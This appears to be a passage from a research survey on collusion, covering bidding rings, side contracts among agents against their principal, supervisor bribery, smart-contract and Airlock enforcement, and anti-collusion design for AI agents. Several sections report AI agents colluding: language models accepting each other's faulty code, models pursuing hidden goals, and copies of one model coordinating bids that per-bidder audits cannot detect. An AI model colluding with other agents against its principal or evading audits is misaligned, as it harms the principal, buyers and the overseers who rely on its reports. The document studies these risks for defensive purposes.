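Economists studied this problem in rings of human bidders long before the work on learning agents. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) distinguishes weak cartels, whose members can't make side payments, from strong ones, which can make them and can also exclude newcomers. A weak cartel can do no better than have everyone submit the same bid. The seller then has to pick a winner at random, so the item often goes to a member who doesn't value it most. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) points out that identical bids are also easy to detect, and that each member is tempted to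 bid slightly more and win for certain.

A strong cartel in effect holds its own auction among its members, called a knockout. Suppose three members privately value an item at 100, 80 and 50, and the seller's minimum price is 10. In a design by the economists Daniel Graham and Robert Marshall, each member reports a value to the cartel. The member with the highest report is the only serious bidder in the seller's auction and buys the item for 10, whereas competition among the members would have raised the price to 80. The winner then owes the cartel 70, the difference between the second-highest report and the price. Its own report doesn't affect this payment, so it has no reason to lie, as in a second-price auction.

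#### Dividing the gains

The ring still has to share out the 70. If each member's share depended on its report, a member who expected to lose could exaggerate to get more. Graham and Marshall avoid this by fixing the shares in advance so that they add up to what the ring expects to collect. The ring's income then covers its payments on average, but not after every auction. A later scheme for second-price auctions balances income and payments every time, and no group of members would want to leave it.

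Real rings have used cruder rules. Hendricks and colleagues describe a ring of American stamp buyers that shared the gains according to the members' bids in the knockout, so a losing member could receive more by bidding higher. Members with equal prospects may take equal shares, while stronger bidders may demand more. In procurement, firms can disguise a side payment as a subcontract for part of the work.

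Losing members do much better in such rings than the rival who accepted 0.01 in the second-price example, since equal shares of 70 would give each member about 23. The top bidder in the payment-policy game could offer a token amount because it knew its rival had no better option. Ring members who don't yet know who will win have more reason to insist on a fair split.

#### Rings that leave some bidders out

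The type of auction also affects how much control a ring needs over its members. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) compares rings that can only recommend bids with rings that can control them. In a second-price auction, recommendations are enough to end all competition within the ring. The member with the highest value still bids that value, so another member could win by cheating only if it paid more than it values the item.

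In a first-price auction, the ring gains only if its chosen member bids low, but another member can then slightly outbid it. The ring can remove all competition if it controls its members' bids, but not if it only recommends them. Bidders therefore have more use for a contract that binds their actions in a first-price auction than in a second-price one. Similarly, payments between learning agents can eliminate the seller's revenue in a second-price auction but only reduce it in the first-price example.

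First-price auctions also let outsiders benefit from a ring. Because the ring bids less than its strongest member would have bid alone, an outsider sometimes wins an item it would otherwise have lost, and may even prefer to stay outside the ring. In an ascending auction, the ring bids as high as its strongest member would, so an outsider that wins pays the usual price. Marshall and Marx assume that outsiders know about the ring. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* objects to this assumption because rings are secret.

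#### A cartel without side payments

The Ticino cartel did much better than the theory of weak cartels predicts for a single auction. Its members made no side payments, but they met every week under a written agreement and assigned each contract to one firm. They favoured firms that had little other work or were close to the site, which are usually the firms with the lowest costs. The others submitted higher bids to make the tender look competitive. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt, which other members controlled.

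Imhof and colleagues find that the cartel came close to the best outcome that side payments would have allowed. Its bids followed costs so closely that standard statistical tests often failed to detect the collusion. So firms that regularly bid against each other may not need payments if they can take turns winning and punish cheating. Payments matter more when bidders meet only once or have no other way to influence one another.

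### Fixed policies and visible bids

The results for learning agents assume that users don't change their policies until the agents have learned how to respond, which can take a long time. In the second-price example, suppose M is 5 and the top bidder's agent tries 1,000 wrong bids before it settles on 1. It pays out 5,000 and then gains 0.49 per auction compared with competing, so it needs about 10,000 auctions to recover the money. An advertising agent might get through that many in an hour, whereas the data on the Ticino cartel contain 183 tenders in about six years.

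The model also assumes that every auction sells an identical item and that its value to each bidder never changes. If the values changed, the bidders would have to work out before each auction who should win. They might need an automated knockout to do this, which none of these studies of learning agents has tested.

Finally, a payment that depends on a rival's bid works only if the payer can find out that bid. In a second-price auction with two bidders, the winner can infer it from the price. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the winner sees only its own bid and can't tell whether the rival bid zero or 0.1. Public authorities often remove this obstacle by publishing the bids. In Ticino, all participants could see summaries that listed every bidder and its price. Published bids help regulators detect cartels, but a payment policy could use the same information.

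An auctioneer can make collusion harder by withholding information. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (2009), consider auctions in which a bidder can register under several identities. If the auctioneer doesn't reveal who is behind each identity, a ring member could win under a second identity and avoid paying the others. Bidders who foresee this have less reason to join the ring. Secrecy can make it easier for an auctioneer to favour a bidder, but Marshall and Marx argue that automated auctions reduce this risk.

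Rings also break down when members don't pay what they promised. In a US government timber auction in 1985, three companies agreed that one of them would win and share the logs with the other two. The winner never handed over the logs, and the head of one of the other companies became the government's main witness at the trial. Software that paid automatically would have prevented that dispute, and the government would not have had that witness. Trading bots on blockchains already make automatic payments to have their transactions processed first, although these payments don't usually go to rival bidders in an auction.

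A buyer could instead make it profitable for bidders to admit collusion. Under a rule proposed by Jing Chen and Silvio Micali, bidders state which ring they belong to, and a winning ring receives the lowest price offered by anyone outside it. Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, estimate that this would have raised the cost of highway contracts in California by 1.6% to 5%, depending on whether 4 or 15 of the 413 bidders formed a ring. That is far less than the overcharge in Ticino. But the rule needs a bidder outside the ring to set the price, and in Ticino nearly every road builder belonged to the cartel.

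## Can agents serving one principal contract against it?

Buyers and auctioneers deal with agents that work for someone else. A principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, has more control because it sets its agents' rewards. But if it sets the wrong rewards, the agents' most profitable contract can be an agreement to do less work. Economists call an agreement among agents that excludes the principal a side contract.

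### A contract to stop working

Suppose a company gives two agents the same task and awards a prize of 10 to the one that does better, or splits it between them if they tie. Effort costs an agent 3.

| | Second agent works | Second agent shirks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works | 2, 2 | 7, 0 |
| First agent shirks | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

Working earns an agent 2 more than shirking whatever the other agent does, so both work and earn 2 each. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who works pays the other 3. An agent that works while the other shirks then earns 4 instead of 7, and an agent that shirks while the other works earns 3 instead of 0. Shirking is now better by 1 in either case, so both agents shirk and earn 5 each, and neither pays the other.

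Apart from the numbers, this is the same contract that solved the prisoner's dilemma, with the principal left out of it. If each agent's work is worth 8 to the company, the contract turns the company's profit of 6 into a loss of 10, while the agents gain a total of 6.

The company is vulnerable because it pays out 10 however little the agents do. It could instead pay each agent 5 for working and nothing for shirking. The agents would still earn 2 each by working, at the same cost to the company, but they would earn nothing if both shirked. No side contract could then raise their joint income.

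Withholding the prize when nobody works would be less effective. The agents would earn 4 in total if both worked and 7 if only one did, so they would agree that one works and shares the prize with the other.

### Why principals compare their agents

To pay each agent for its own work, the company must measure that work, and luck often distorts the measurement. If the luck affects both agents, as when a network failure slows them both down, comparing their results removes much of the distortion. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) explains that the best contract then pays an agent less when the other does well, because the other's success suggests that conditions were easy. A prize for the better performer is the extreme form of this relative pay.

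Side contracts undermine this method. Suppose each agent receives 60 cents for every dollar it produces and loses 30 cents for every dollar the other produces. An agent acting alone weighs extra effort against a gain of 60 cents per dollar produced. Together, the two agents gain only 30 cents from that dollar, so they would agree to work less. If they compete for a fixed prize, extra work gains them nothing jointly.

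Relative pay can also do harm without a side contract, since each agent benefits from sabotaging the other. Agents that maximised their joint income under the 60-and-30-cent scheme would have no reason to sabotage each other.

### When side contracts help the principal

A principal that expects side contracts can sometimes benefit from them. Suppose the company instead pays each agent 30 cents for every dollar that either of them produces. Without a side contract, each agent would work only as hard as 30 cents per dollar justifies. But together they receive 60 cents per dollar, so if they can see each other's effort and make payments to each other depend on it, they will agree to work as hard as 60 cents justifies.

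The company gets the same effort as if it paid each agent 60 cents for its own output alone. But each agent's income now depends on two results, so good luck on one can offset bad luck on the other. If the two agents' luck is independent, the variance of each agent's income halves. Risk-averse agents accept lower average pay when their income is steadier, so the company saves money.

This benefit depends on the agents knowing something that the principal doesn't. *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (Itoh, 1990) shows that side contracts never help the principal if the agents can't see each other's effort. The agents can then only insure each other against bad results, which weakens their incentive to work. The principal could have included any useful insurance in their original pay.

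The benefit also disappears when the agents' luck is too similar. Itoh reports that Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, found that the principal prefers side contracts only if the correlation between the agents' random errors is below a cut-off. For two identical agents in Itoh's version of the model, the cut-off is exactly ½. The table compares the variance of each agent's income under the two methods for the same incentive to work, with the variance under individual pay without side contracts set to 100%.

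| Correlation | Relative pay, no side contracts | Shared pay with side contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 95% |

If ρ is the correlation, the two columns are 1 − ρ² and (1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

Side contracts can also help the principal when it sees only the agents' total output, provided that the agents have similar costs and attitudes to risk. If the agents' luck is also independent and their tasks are separate, the principal gains nothing more by measuring each agent's output.

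Itoh's results assume that agents always keep their promises to each other and that the principal can't use their reports about each other's effort. If the principal could use such reports and the agents didn't collude, it could in theory do even better by asking each agent what the other had done. Itoh excludes this option because effort is often hard to define in a formal contract.

The argument seems weaker for software agents than for people. A reinforcement learner that maximises its expected reward is indifferent to risk, so the principal saves nothing by making its reward steadier. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, which would put them on the wrong side of the cut-off. Both points are inferences from the theory, and an agent trained to avoid risk could behave differently.

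### Paying the supervisor to look away

A principal that can't judge its agents' work may hire a supervisor, but the agents can collude with the supervisor too. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that became a 1986 article, gives the example of a worker who makes parts and an engineer who checks a sample for faults. The principal knows only that the parts have arrived and what the engineer reports.

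If the principal can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, it can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on the report. If payments are hidden, the worker can share its pay with the engineer in return for a clean report. Tirole shows that the engineer's reports are then worthless, so the principal wouldn't hire an engineer.

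Suppose the worker loses 10 when the engineer reports a fault. If the principal pays the engineer less than 10 for the report, the pair earn more by hiding the fault. If it pays 10 or more, a reported fault costs the pair nothing, so they have no joint reason to avoid faults. No reward for the engineer solves both problems if the two can make a deal before the worker starts.

A deal is easier to prevent if the worker and the engineer can negotiate only after a fault has occurred. A reward slightly above 10 for reporting the fault is then more than the worker would pay to hide it. The worker still loses 10 for a fault, so it has a reason to avoid one. But *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) also analyses early deals, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring.

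The principal does better than in Tirole's result if it can eventually observe something else related to quality, such as customer complaints. Tying the engineer's pay to those complaints gives the engineer a reason to push the worker. If the outcome is money and the engineer is indifferent to risk, the principal loses nothing to collusion, because it can take a fixed sum and leave the engineer with the rest, including any losses from poor work.

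In the 1986 model, as Itoh describes it, the agent knows its own productivity and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of it. The principal can design pay that leaves the two no reason to hide the evidence, but ends up with less than if side contracts were impossible. Tirole cites evidence that such coalitions form in practice. The sociologist Michel Crozier found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with the workers they oversaw, which made it hard to get information from the foremen.

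The risk of collusion depends on secrecy rather than on delegation itself. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a principal that lets a delegate contract with an agent but limits the terms the delegate may offer. For example, a company might let its purchasing division negotiate with a supplier but set a maximum price for each quantity. Because the principal can observe these contracts, it doesn't have to worry about collusion, although delegation can still limit what the principal achieves.

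### Designing pay that survives collusion

Agents that want to collude may also have secrets from each other. To divide work efficiently, for example, they need to know which of them has the lower cost, and each may have a reason to lie about it. A principal can exploit this difficulty.

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies side contracts between agents with private information. According to the summary in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006), the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if one agent's private information reveals nothing about the other's. The original proof covers two agents, each with two possible types, such as low cost and high cost.

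The conclusion changes when the agents' private information is correlated. Without collusion, a principal can check one agent's report against the other's and reach the most efficient outcome, but colluding agents can coordinate their reports. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) shows that in a public-good setting the best collusion-proof scheme then has to depart from that outcome, so collusion leaves the principal worse off.

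Che and Kim extend the favourable result to many more settings, provided the agents are indifferent to risk. With at least three agents, the result usually holds even when their information is correlated. In Che and Kim's method, the principal "sells the firm" to the agents, so that the principal receives a fixed amount and the agents bear all the gains and losses from their actions.

In their procurement example, with amounts multiplied by 100, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only that supplier knows it. In a second-price tender, the buyer pays about 67 on average if the suppliers compete, and 100 if they collude by paying each other.

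The buyer can instead pay a fixed 67 to the supplier with the higher bid, which must then hire the lower bidder at the price that bidder asked. In equilibrium, a supplier bids 50 plus a third of its cost. If the costs are 30 and 60, the suppliers bid 60 and 70. The cheaper one does the job for 60 and makes a profit of 30, while the other receives 67, pays 60 and keeps 7. The suppliers can't gain by colluding, because the buyer's payment is fixed and the cheaper supplier already does the job.

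This scheme requires suppliers that can bear losses. If the job would cost one supplier 80 and the other 90, the first asks for about 77, and the second pays out 10 more than it receives. Each supplier must also commit to taking part before it can arrange any collusion, so the result doesn't cover suppliers that agree to boycott the tender.

In the prize example, the company could charge the two agents 6 in total and let them keep the 16 that their work produces. If both work, they have 16 − 6 − 6 = 4 left between them, the same as under competition, and the company still makes 6. If both shirk, they lose 6. Together they now do best by working, but they must be able to pay the company even when the work goes badly.

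### AI agents with a common principal

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that principal-agent economics applies when a supervising language model, acting as the principal, splits a task among other models and combines their answers. The supervisor may not see everything in a sub-agent's context window or the reasoning behind its answer, and can't easily infer its intentions from its parameters. Checking all the intermediate steps would take a lot of work.

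Hidden information is harmless if the sub-agents share the supervisor's goal. Rauba and colleagues argue that sub-agents may not share it, citing tests in which models pursued hidden goals or deceived people. Those tests are evidence that a model can act against its principal, but they don't show that several models would contract with each other to do it. The paper's worked example, in which a goldmine owner motivates a miner with a bonus, has only one agent and therefore no side contracts.

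Agents also need something to trade before they can make a side contract. Copies of a model that all pursue their user's goal have no reason to reward one another for shirking. The theory fits better when each agent has its own reward, budget or score. Rewarding agents separately, perhaps to make them more accountable, could therefore give them something to trade.

Research on contracts between a principal and learning agents mostly concerns the payments the principal offers. In the work by Ivanov and colleagues, the principal first learns what payments to offer while it has access to the agent's learning problem, then faces an agent it can't look inside. It can add small extra payments, which they call nudging, to stop that agent from deviating. The principal can't charge an agent, so it can't use the scheme of selling the firm to the agent.

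In the Coin Game, side contracts between the agents might save the principal money. The outcome the principal wants is also the best joint outcome for the agents, so if they could sign a binding contract to leave each other's coins alone, the principal might not have to pay them at all.

The experiments by Haupt and colleagues and by Tewolde and colleagues let agents agree on payments to each other, but included no principal that could lose from the agreement. They still suggest that current models could write the contract in the prize example. In Tewolde and colleagues' format, that contract is two numbers, −3 for working and 0 for shirking. The game has the same structure as their prisoner's dilemma, where most of the models' proposals worked. As in the traveller's dilemma, a model couldn't tell from the payoffs alone who would lose, which here is its employer.

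Agents may not need payments to collude. The language models in Cahyono's code-checking experiment broke the rules together without them, because both usually gained by accepting each other's work. Payments would matter more if breaking the rules benefited one agent and exposed the other to a penalty.

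## What could enforce an agreement that courts will not?

In the simulations, an agent can't break a contract because the environment changes the agent's reward automatically. Outside a simulation, the parties to an ordinary contract can go to court, but firms that fix prices can't, because no court will order a seller to pay its rival for undercutting the agreed price. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) explains that collusion therefore usually runs without legally binding agreements, and firms keep their promises only while doing so is profitable.

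Some human cartels have found substitutes for court enforcement. The road builders in Ticino could cut off a cheat's supply of asphalt. The timber companies had only a promise, which the winner broke. Binding contracts between software agents would also need something other than a court or a simulator to enforce them.

### Three things an enforcer needs

An enforcer has to observe the relevant action, hold assets it can transfer, and follow a rule that no signatory can change alone. A simulated environment easily meets all three conditions because it computes every action and reward.

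The theorem on reward-transfer contracts assumes that agents see each other's actions, so every breach can be detected. If the enforcer misses some breaches, the fine has to be larger. In the simulated pricing market, a seller whose rival charges $1.92 gains about $7 by cutting its price. A fine of slightly more than $7 deters the cut if the enforcer always detects it. If the enforcer detects only one cut in four, the fine has to exceed about $28, and if it never detects them, no fine is large enough.

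A real enforcer can also take only a deposit or some other asset within its reach, whereas a simulator can subtract any number from an agent's reward. Putting up that asset can be expensive even if nobody intends to break the contract. In the example of a second-price auction between learning agents, the top bidder would have to deposit 5,000, for an item worth 1, to cover the wrong bids its agent makes while learning.

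How hard these conditions are to meet depends on what the contract is about.

| | Can an enforcer observe the action? | What could it hold? | Who could undo the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Yes, except for secret discounts | Deposits, or revenue that passes through a marketplace | Whoever runs the program |
| Sealed bids | Only if someone publishes them or a program submits them | Deposits | Whoever runs the program |
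| Effort for a principal | Seldom directly | Little, unless the agents have their own budgets | The principal |

Posted prices are the easiest to monitor because anyone can read them, though a seller could still offer private discounts or better quality for the same price. With sealed bids, only the auctioneer is sure to see every bid, and the auctioneer is left out of the agreement. If a program submits the agreed bids itself, nobody has to check them for cheating afterwards, but a bidder might still enter a second bid under another name.

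Agreements about effort are the hardest to enforce, because agents may be no better than their principal at measuring how hard a colleague worked. Software leaves logs, but the principal usually controls those, along with the agents' budgets and rewards, and can also reset the agents. Two agents in training that agreed to shirk and share a prize could not transfer the reward, since only the principal's software can do that.

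### Smart contracts and deposits

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers store and update together under fixed rules. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger. It can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met, and on a public blockchain no single party can change the program or take the money back. If each party to an agreement deposits money that it loses by breaking the terms, the smart contract provides both the assets and the fixed rule needed to enforce the agreement.

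A smart contract can react only to data on the ledger. An outside source has to record what a shop charged or whether a worker made an effort, and the signatories have to trust that source.

Schrepel argues that smart contracts could change the nature of collusion by enforcing agreements automatically, which would let firms make binding agreements and rely less on threats of price wars. In one of Schrepel's scenarios, four companies pay tokens into a common pot, and a smart contract redistributes them according to each company's behaviour. According to research that Schrepel cites, about half of all collusive agreements end through internal conflict, mostly after someone has cheated, so automatic enforcement could matter a good deal.

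The article also describes a "visibility effect", in which colluders can check one another's recorded transactions more easily, and an "opacity effect", in which outsiders see only coded entries under pseudonyms, or nothing at all if the blockchain is private. Schrepel therefore expects cartels to become more common and more profitable, but not necessarily longer-lasting, since firms could also automate their exit.

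Enforcement by code has several limits. Code is inflexible, and a cartel has to adapt when costs or demand change. Its members could leave some terms to human judgment, but would then lose automatic enforcement of those terms. They can still cheat in ways the code doesn't detect. The owner of a private blockchain may be able to rewrite its records, in which case the rule is only as reliable as the owner. Punishment can also destabilise a cartel, since past cartels that punished a member were less stable than others.

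Buyers and competition authorities can still see suspicious prices when firms collude through a blockchain. A public ledger also keeps a permanent record, which investigators can use if they link its pseudonyms to firms. Schrepel's argument relies on invented scenarios, so it shows what the technology might allow but not what firms have done with it.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

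Smart contracts can bind an agent's actions as well as its money, and can make one agent's commitment depend on what the others commit to. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that bidders who can make such commitments can take nearly all of an auctioneer's revenue without paying each other anything. The attacks are named after Stackelberg's model of a market in which a dominant firm commits to its plan first and the others respond.

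Suppose three bidders compete for two identical items in a first-price auction. Each wants one item, and they value it at 4, 6 and 9. They know one another's values. The two stronger bidders only have to outbid the weakest, so each pays slightly more than 4.

Now suppose the strongest bidder can commit first. It commits to bidding two cents if the other two commit to bidding one cent each, and to bidding slightly more than 4 otherwise. If they agree, the strongest bidder gets an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second one. Both agree, because the middle bidder expects about 3 (half of 6) from this lottery rather than the 2 it would earn in the ordinary auction, and the weakest expects about 2 (half of 4) rather than nothing.

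The low prices depend on the commitments, because without them either bidder in the lottery could win for certain by raising its bid by a few cents.

The weakest bidder can also lead. It threatens to bid slightly more than 6 unless the others enter the lottery. If it carried out the threat, it would pay 6 for an item worth 4 to it, the middle bidder would get nothing, and the strongest would have to pay about 6 and earn 3. The lottery offers the middle and strongest bidders 3 and 4.5 respectively, so they enter it. The table omits the cents.

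| | No commitments | Strongest bidder leads | Weakest bidder leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder with value 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder with value 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bidder with value 9 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Auctioneer | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 11.5 |

In the last column, the strongest bidder agrees to a deal that leaves it worse off than if nobody could make commitments. The theorem on reward-transfer contracts rules this out for those contracts, because a refusal always returns everyone to the original game. A binding commitment makes an empty threat credible, which changes what a bidder gets if it refuses. The right to refuse therefore no longer guarantees that a bidder who signs does at least as well as in the original game.

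#### When the attack works

The attack needs at least three bidders. It works in first-price and second-price auctions of several identical items, and in Ethereum's fee system, where users bid for space in the blockchain's next block of transactions. Users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and can add a tip for whoever assembles the block. The attack would remove almost all of the tips but not the base fee.

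The bidders' values also have to be fairly close, because a bidder who values the item highly would rather pay for it than risk losing it in a lottery. With 150 bidders and 100 items, for example, the highest value has to be less than about three times that of the strongest losing bidder. The leader can relax this condition by promising free items to the bidders with the highest values. The plan can also work when some bidders are unaware of it. Risk-averse bidders are harder to persuade, since they prefer a guaranteed item to a lottery ticket.

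Landis and Schwartzbach argue that the attack almost always works when values follow a uniform distribution and there are up to 53% more bidders than items. The result looks more sensitive to the exact values than they suggest. With two items and three bidders who value an item at 1, 2 and 3, the middle bidder expects exactly 1 from either the lottery or the auction. The strongest bidder in the lottery faces the same tie whenever values are evenly spaced from zero, so small differences in the values decide whether that bidder joins.

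The results also assume that bidders know each other's values. This is more realistic on a blockchain, where pending transactions are public, than in a sealed-bid tender. The paper proves that going along with the leader is an equilibrium, but it doesn't test whether people or learning agents would find the plan.

Blockchains are the natural setting for such commitments, but a bidder could also back them with its reputation or with staked money. A bidder known for always carrying out its threats might not need any special technology.

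#### Games that commitments leave unchanged

An auctioneer would like to know in advance whether its rules are vulnerable to such commitments. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) calls a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make them, in any order, doesn't change the payoffs they can get in equilibrium.

A simple game without this property has two players, one of whom owns a coin. The owner can keep the coin or hand it over, and the other player can then destroy them both. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the other player wouldn't choose to die over it. But if the other player can commit to destroying them both unless it gets the coin, the owner hands it over.

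Testing for resilience is easy in games with two players and no hidden information. No efficient general method is known for larger games, and the problem is already hard with three players and hidden information. A game that is resilient when a given number of players can make commitments remains resilient when fewer can, which helps designers.

Deposits don't guarantee resilience either. The paper compares two published escrow systems, in which a neutral mechanism holds a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. Only one is resilient. In the other, a seller can use a commitment to force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived and lose its deposit.

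Resilience isn't always desirable, because a game that prevents every harmful commitment may also prevent helpful ones. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, isn't resilient, because a conditional commitment to silence leaves both prisoners better off.

### Blocking a breach instead of punishing it

A deposit makes a breach expensive but doesn't prevent it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that stops an AI agent from taking any action that would break its contract. The agent runs in a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a set of approved tools. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a formal proof that the action will respect the contract, whatever response the tool returns. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when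 finding it is hard, so the agent does the difficult work.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 by a separate language model, which both sides choose in advance. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it can't prove that the hotel qualifies, so the booking doesn't go through. The Airlock also holds a fee of €300. It pays the agency, without asking the family again, once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. It refunds the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass.

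#### What the system guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. The fee goes to the agency only if the goal has been met, and a contract with a deadline starts to close by that deadline. This result doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the job, since the agent may fail to find the proofs it needs.

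These guarantees rest on assumptions about everything except the agent's intentions:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the Airlock runs as specified.
- The contract starts in a state that meets its conditions, and the Airlock's own actions preserve them.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything that can happen while a tool is in use.
- The Airlock's records match the outside world.
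- The written conditions capture what the parties actually want.
- The agent has no other way to act.

The assumption about the written conditions can easily fail. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. Whether records match the world often depends on outside companies, such as a hotel that has to honour its confirmation.

In work on learning agents, this is called an action-binding contract. It doesn't need a fine that outweighs every possible gain from cheating, so it avoids the large deposits that a reward-transfer contract may require. But it needs control over everything the agent can do.

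#### Is the design neutral about an agreement's purpose?

The Airlock checks whether an action complies with the contract, not how the contract affects anyone else. A rule against charging less than 60 is as easy to state formally as a €2,000 limit on travel spending. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may benefit its parties while harming others, and that credible commitments can support harmful coordination. They suggest that some contracts might need approval or disclosure before an Airlock accepts them, but do not specify which agreements to permit.

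The system is still some way from enforcing a cartel. The published results cover one agent under one contract, and the researchers leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper. The Airlock also binds only the agent, not the firm that owns it. A seller whose pricing agent can't go below 60 could offer a lower price through another agent or a salesperson, and its partners would again have to detect the lower price themselves.

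Agents that wanted to shirk together would need someone to run them inside an Airlock and accept the contract's terms. That would normally be the principal they wanted to cheat.

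## Can agents be allowed to contract without forming cartels?

Software that enforces a travel booking could enforce a price-fixing agreement just as reliably, so someone has to decide which contracts agents may sign. A regulator or platform could let outsiders refuse a contract, restrict its terms, inspect what agents have signed, or make collusion less profitable. Most of the experiments concern the last approach, and none of the experiments described below let sellers sign binding contracts.

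### Letting outsiders refuse

In the Cournot example, a single agent held a veto on behalf of all the buyers. Separate buyers would need a voting rule, and whether the veto works depends on which rule they use. The following calculation is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Suppose 100 identical buyers share the market. Each has a surplus of 32 without a contract and 18 if the sellers sign one. The contract therefore costs each buyer 14, or 1,400 in total, and earns the sellers only 400.

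If every buyer has to consent, the cartel fails, because each buyer would want at least 14 and the sellers can't afford the total of 1,400. But a unanimity rule also lets any one buyer block a contract that would help all the others, or demand a large payment for not blocking it.

A majority vote removes that power but is cheap to manipulate. The sellers can offer 1 to every buyer that votes yes. A buyer that expects most of the others to accept knows its own vote won't change the result, so it takes the 1. If all the buyers reason this way, the sellers spend 100, keep 300, and leave each buyer 13 worse off. The buyers would avoid this outcome if they expected one another to vote no.

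A marketplace could hold the veto on the buyers' behalf, but it may not share their interests. In the Cournot example, the contract raises the sellers' revenue from 3,200 to 3,600, so a marketplace that takes a 10% commission would earn 360 instead of 320 by approving it. A public agency wouldn't have this conflict, but it would need to know a lot about demand and costs.

A principal can use a veto more easily, because it is a single party and already controls its agents. Requiring approval also seems better than banning side contracts, because some of them save the principal money. But the principal still has to understand what it approves. It could quickly see the problem with a contract that charges agents 3 for working, but a long agreement in ordinary language would take more effort to understand. A veto also wouldn't stop agents that return favours without a contract, like the models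 that accepted each other's unverified code.

Auctioneers already use a weaker form of consent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes certificates in which bidders attest that they haven't consulted their competitors. A certificate makes later prosecution easier, though it doesn't stop bidders from talking. An auctioneer could similarly ask bidders to certify that their software makes no payments to rivals.

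### Restricting the terms

A platform could also limit what payments may depend on. It might let agents charge one another for pollution or delays, but not for prices, sales or bids. This would block both the Cournot contract, which charges a seller 30 for each extra unit, and the payments for low bids in auctions.

It would also block the fishing contract that charges a boat 3 units of reward per catch while the stock is low, because a catch is a quantity for sale. Landing fewer fish raises their price, so the same terms can protect a fishery and exploit its customers. A list of permitted triggers is therefore not enough to determine whether a contract is harmful.

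Capping the payments has a different drawback, because a cap that only reduces the harm from a cartel can remove the whole benefit of a useful contract. Suppose a platform halves the charge in the Cournot example by capping it at 15. Each seller then sells 35 units instead of 30, and the price is 50, halfway between the competitive price of 40 and the monopoly price of 60, so the cap halves the harm from the cartel. In the prisoner's dilemma, halving the fine would leave both prisoners informing, as any fine below 1 does.

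A platform might instead withhold the information needed to enforce a contract. If the sellers' enforcer sees only the market price, no contract whose transfers sum to zero can support the cartel in a single round. The European Commission used a similar remedy against signalling when it made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. But the paper warns that limits on communication hinder legitimate cooperation.

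Such limits can even cause rule-breaking, as the short message limit did in Cahyono's code-checking experiment. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, models that had been colluding accepted only 2 of the 135 faulty pieces.

### Inspecting contracts, prices and reasoning

An auditor needs a record of the contract's full terms, including payments that the signatories expect never to make. A record of completed payments isn't enough, because the Cournot contract leads to none. From the full terms, the auditor can work out how the contract changes each seller's best choice, and needn't guess why the price is high.

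This works only for contracts that agents record. A platform can refuse to enforce unrecorded contracts, but the agents might use another enforcer or disguise a payment as a subcontract, as some human bidding rings have done.

Auditing prices can reveal collusion that leaves no contract behind, but it can also miss some collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that bidders can coordinate profitably without changing the pattern of any single bidder's bids.

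Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each bid uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The seller receives the higher bid, which averages ⅔ if the bids are independent but ½ if they are always identical, a loss of a quarter of the seller's revenue. Each bidder's own bid history is statistically the same in both cases, so a test that examines one bidder at a time and wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag only 5% of colluding bidders, however much data it has.

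The bidders could coordinate without exchanging messages, either by deriving their bids from a shared secret key and public data or by running the same language model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models with three prompts each. After controlling for everything an auditor could observe, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of two copies of the same model with different prompts, and almost none between the bids of different models. The correlation between copies is statistically clear but small, and it weakened when the researchers made the models' outputs more random.

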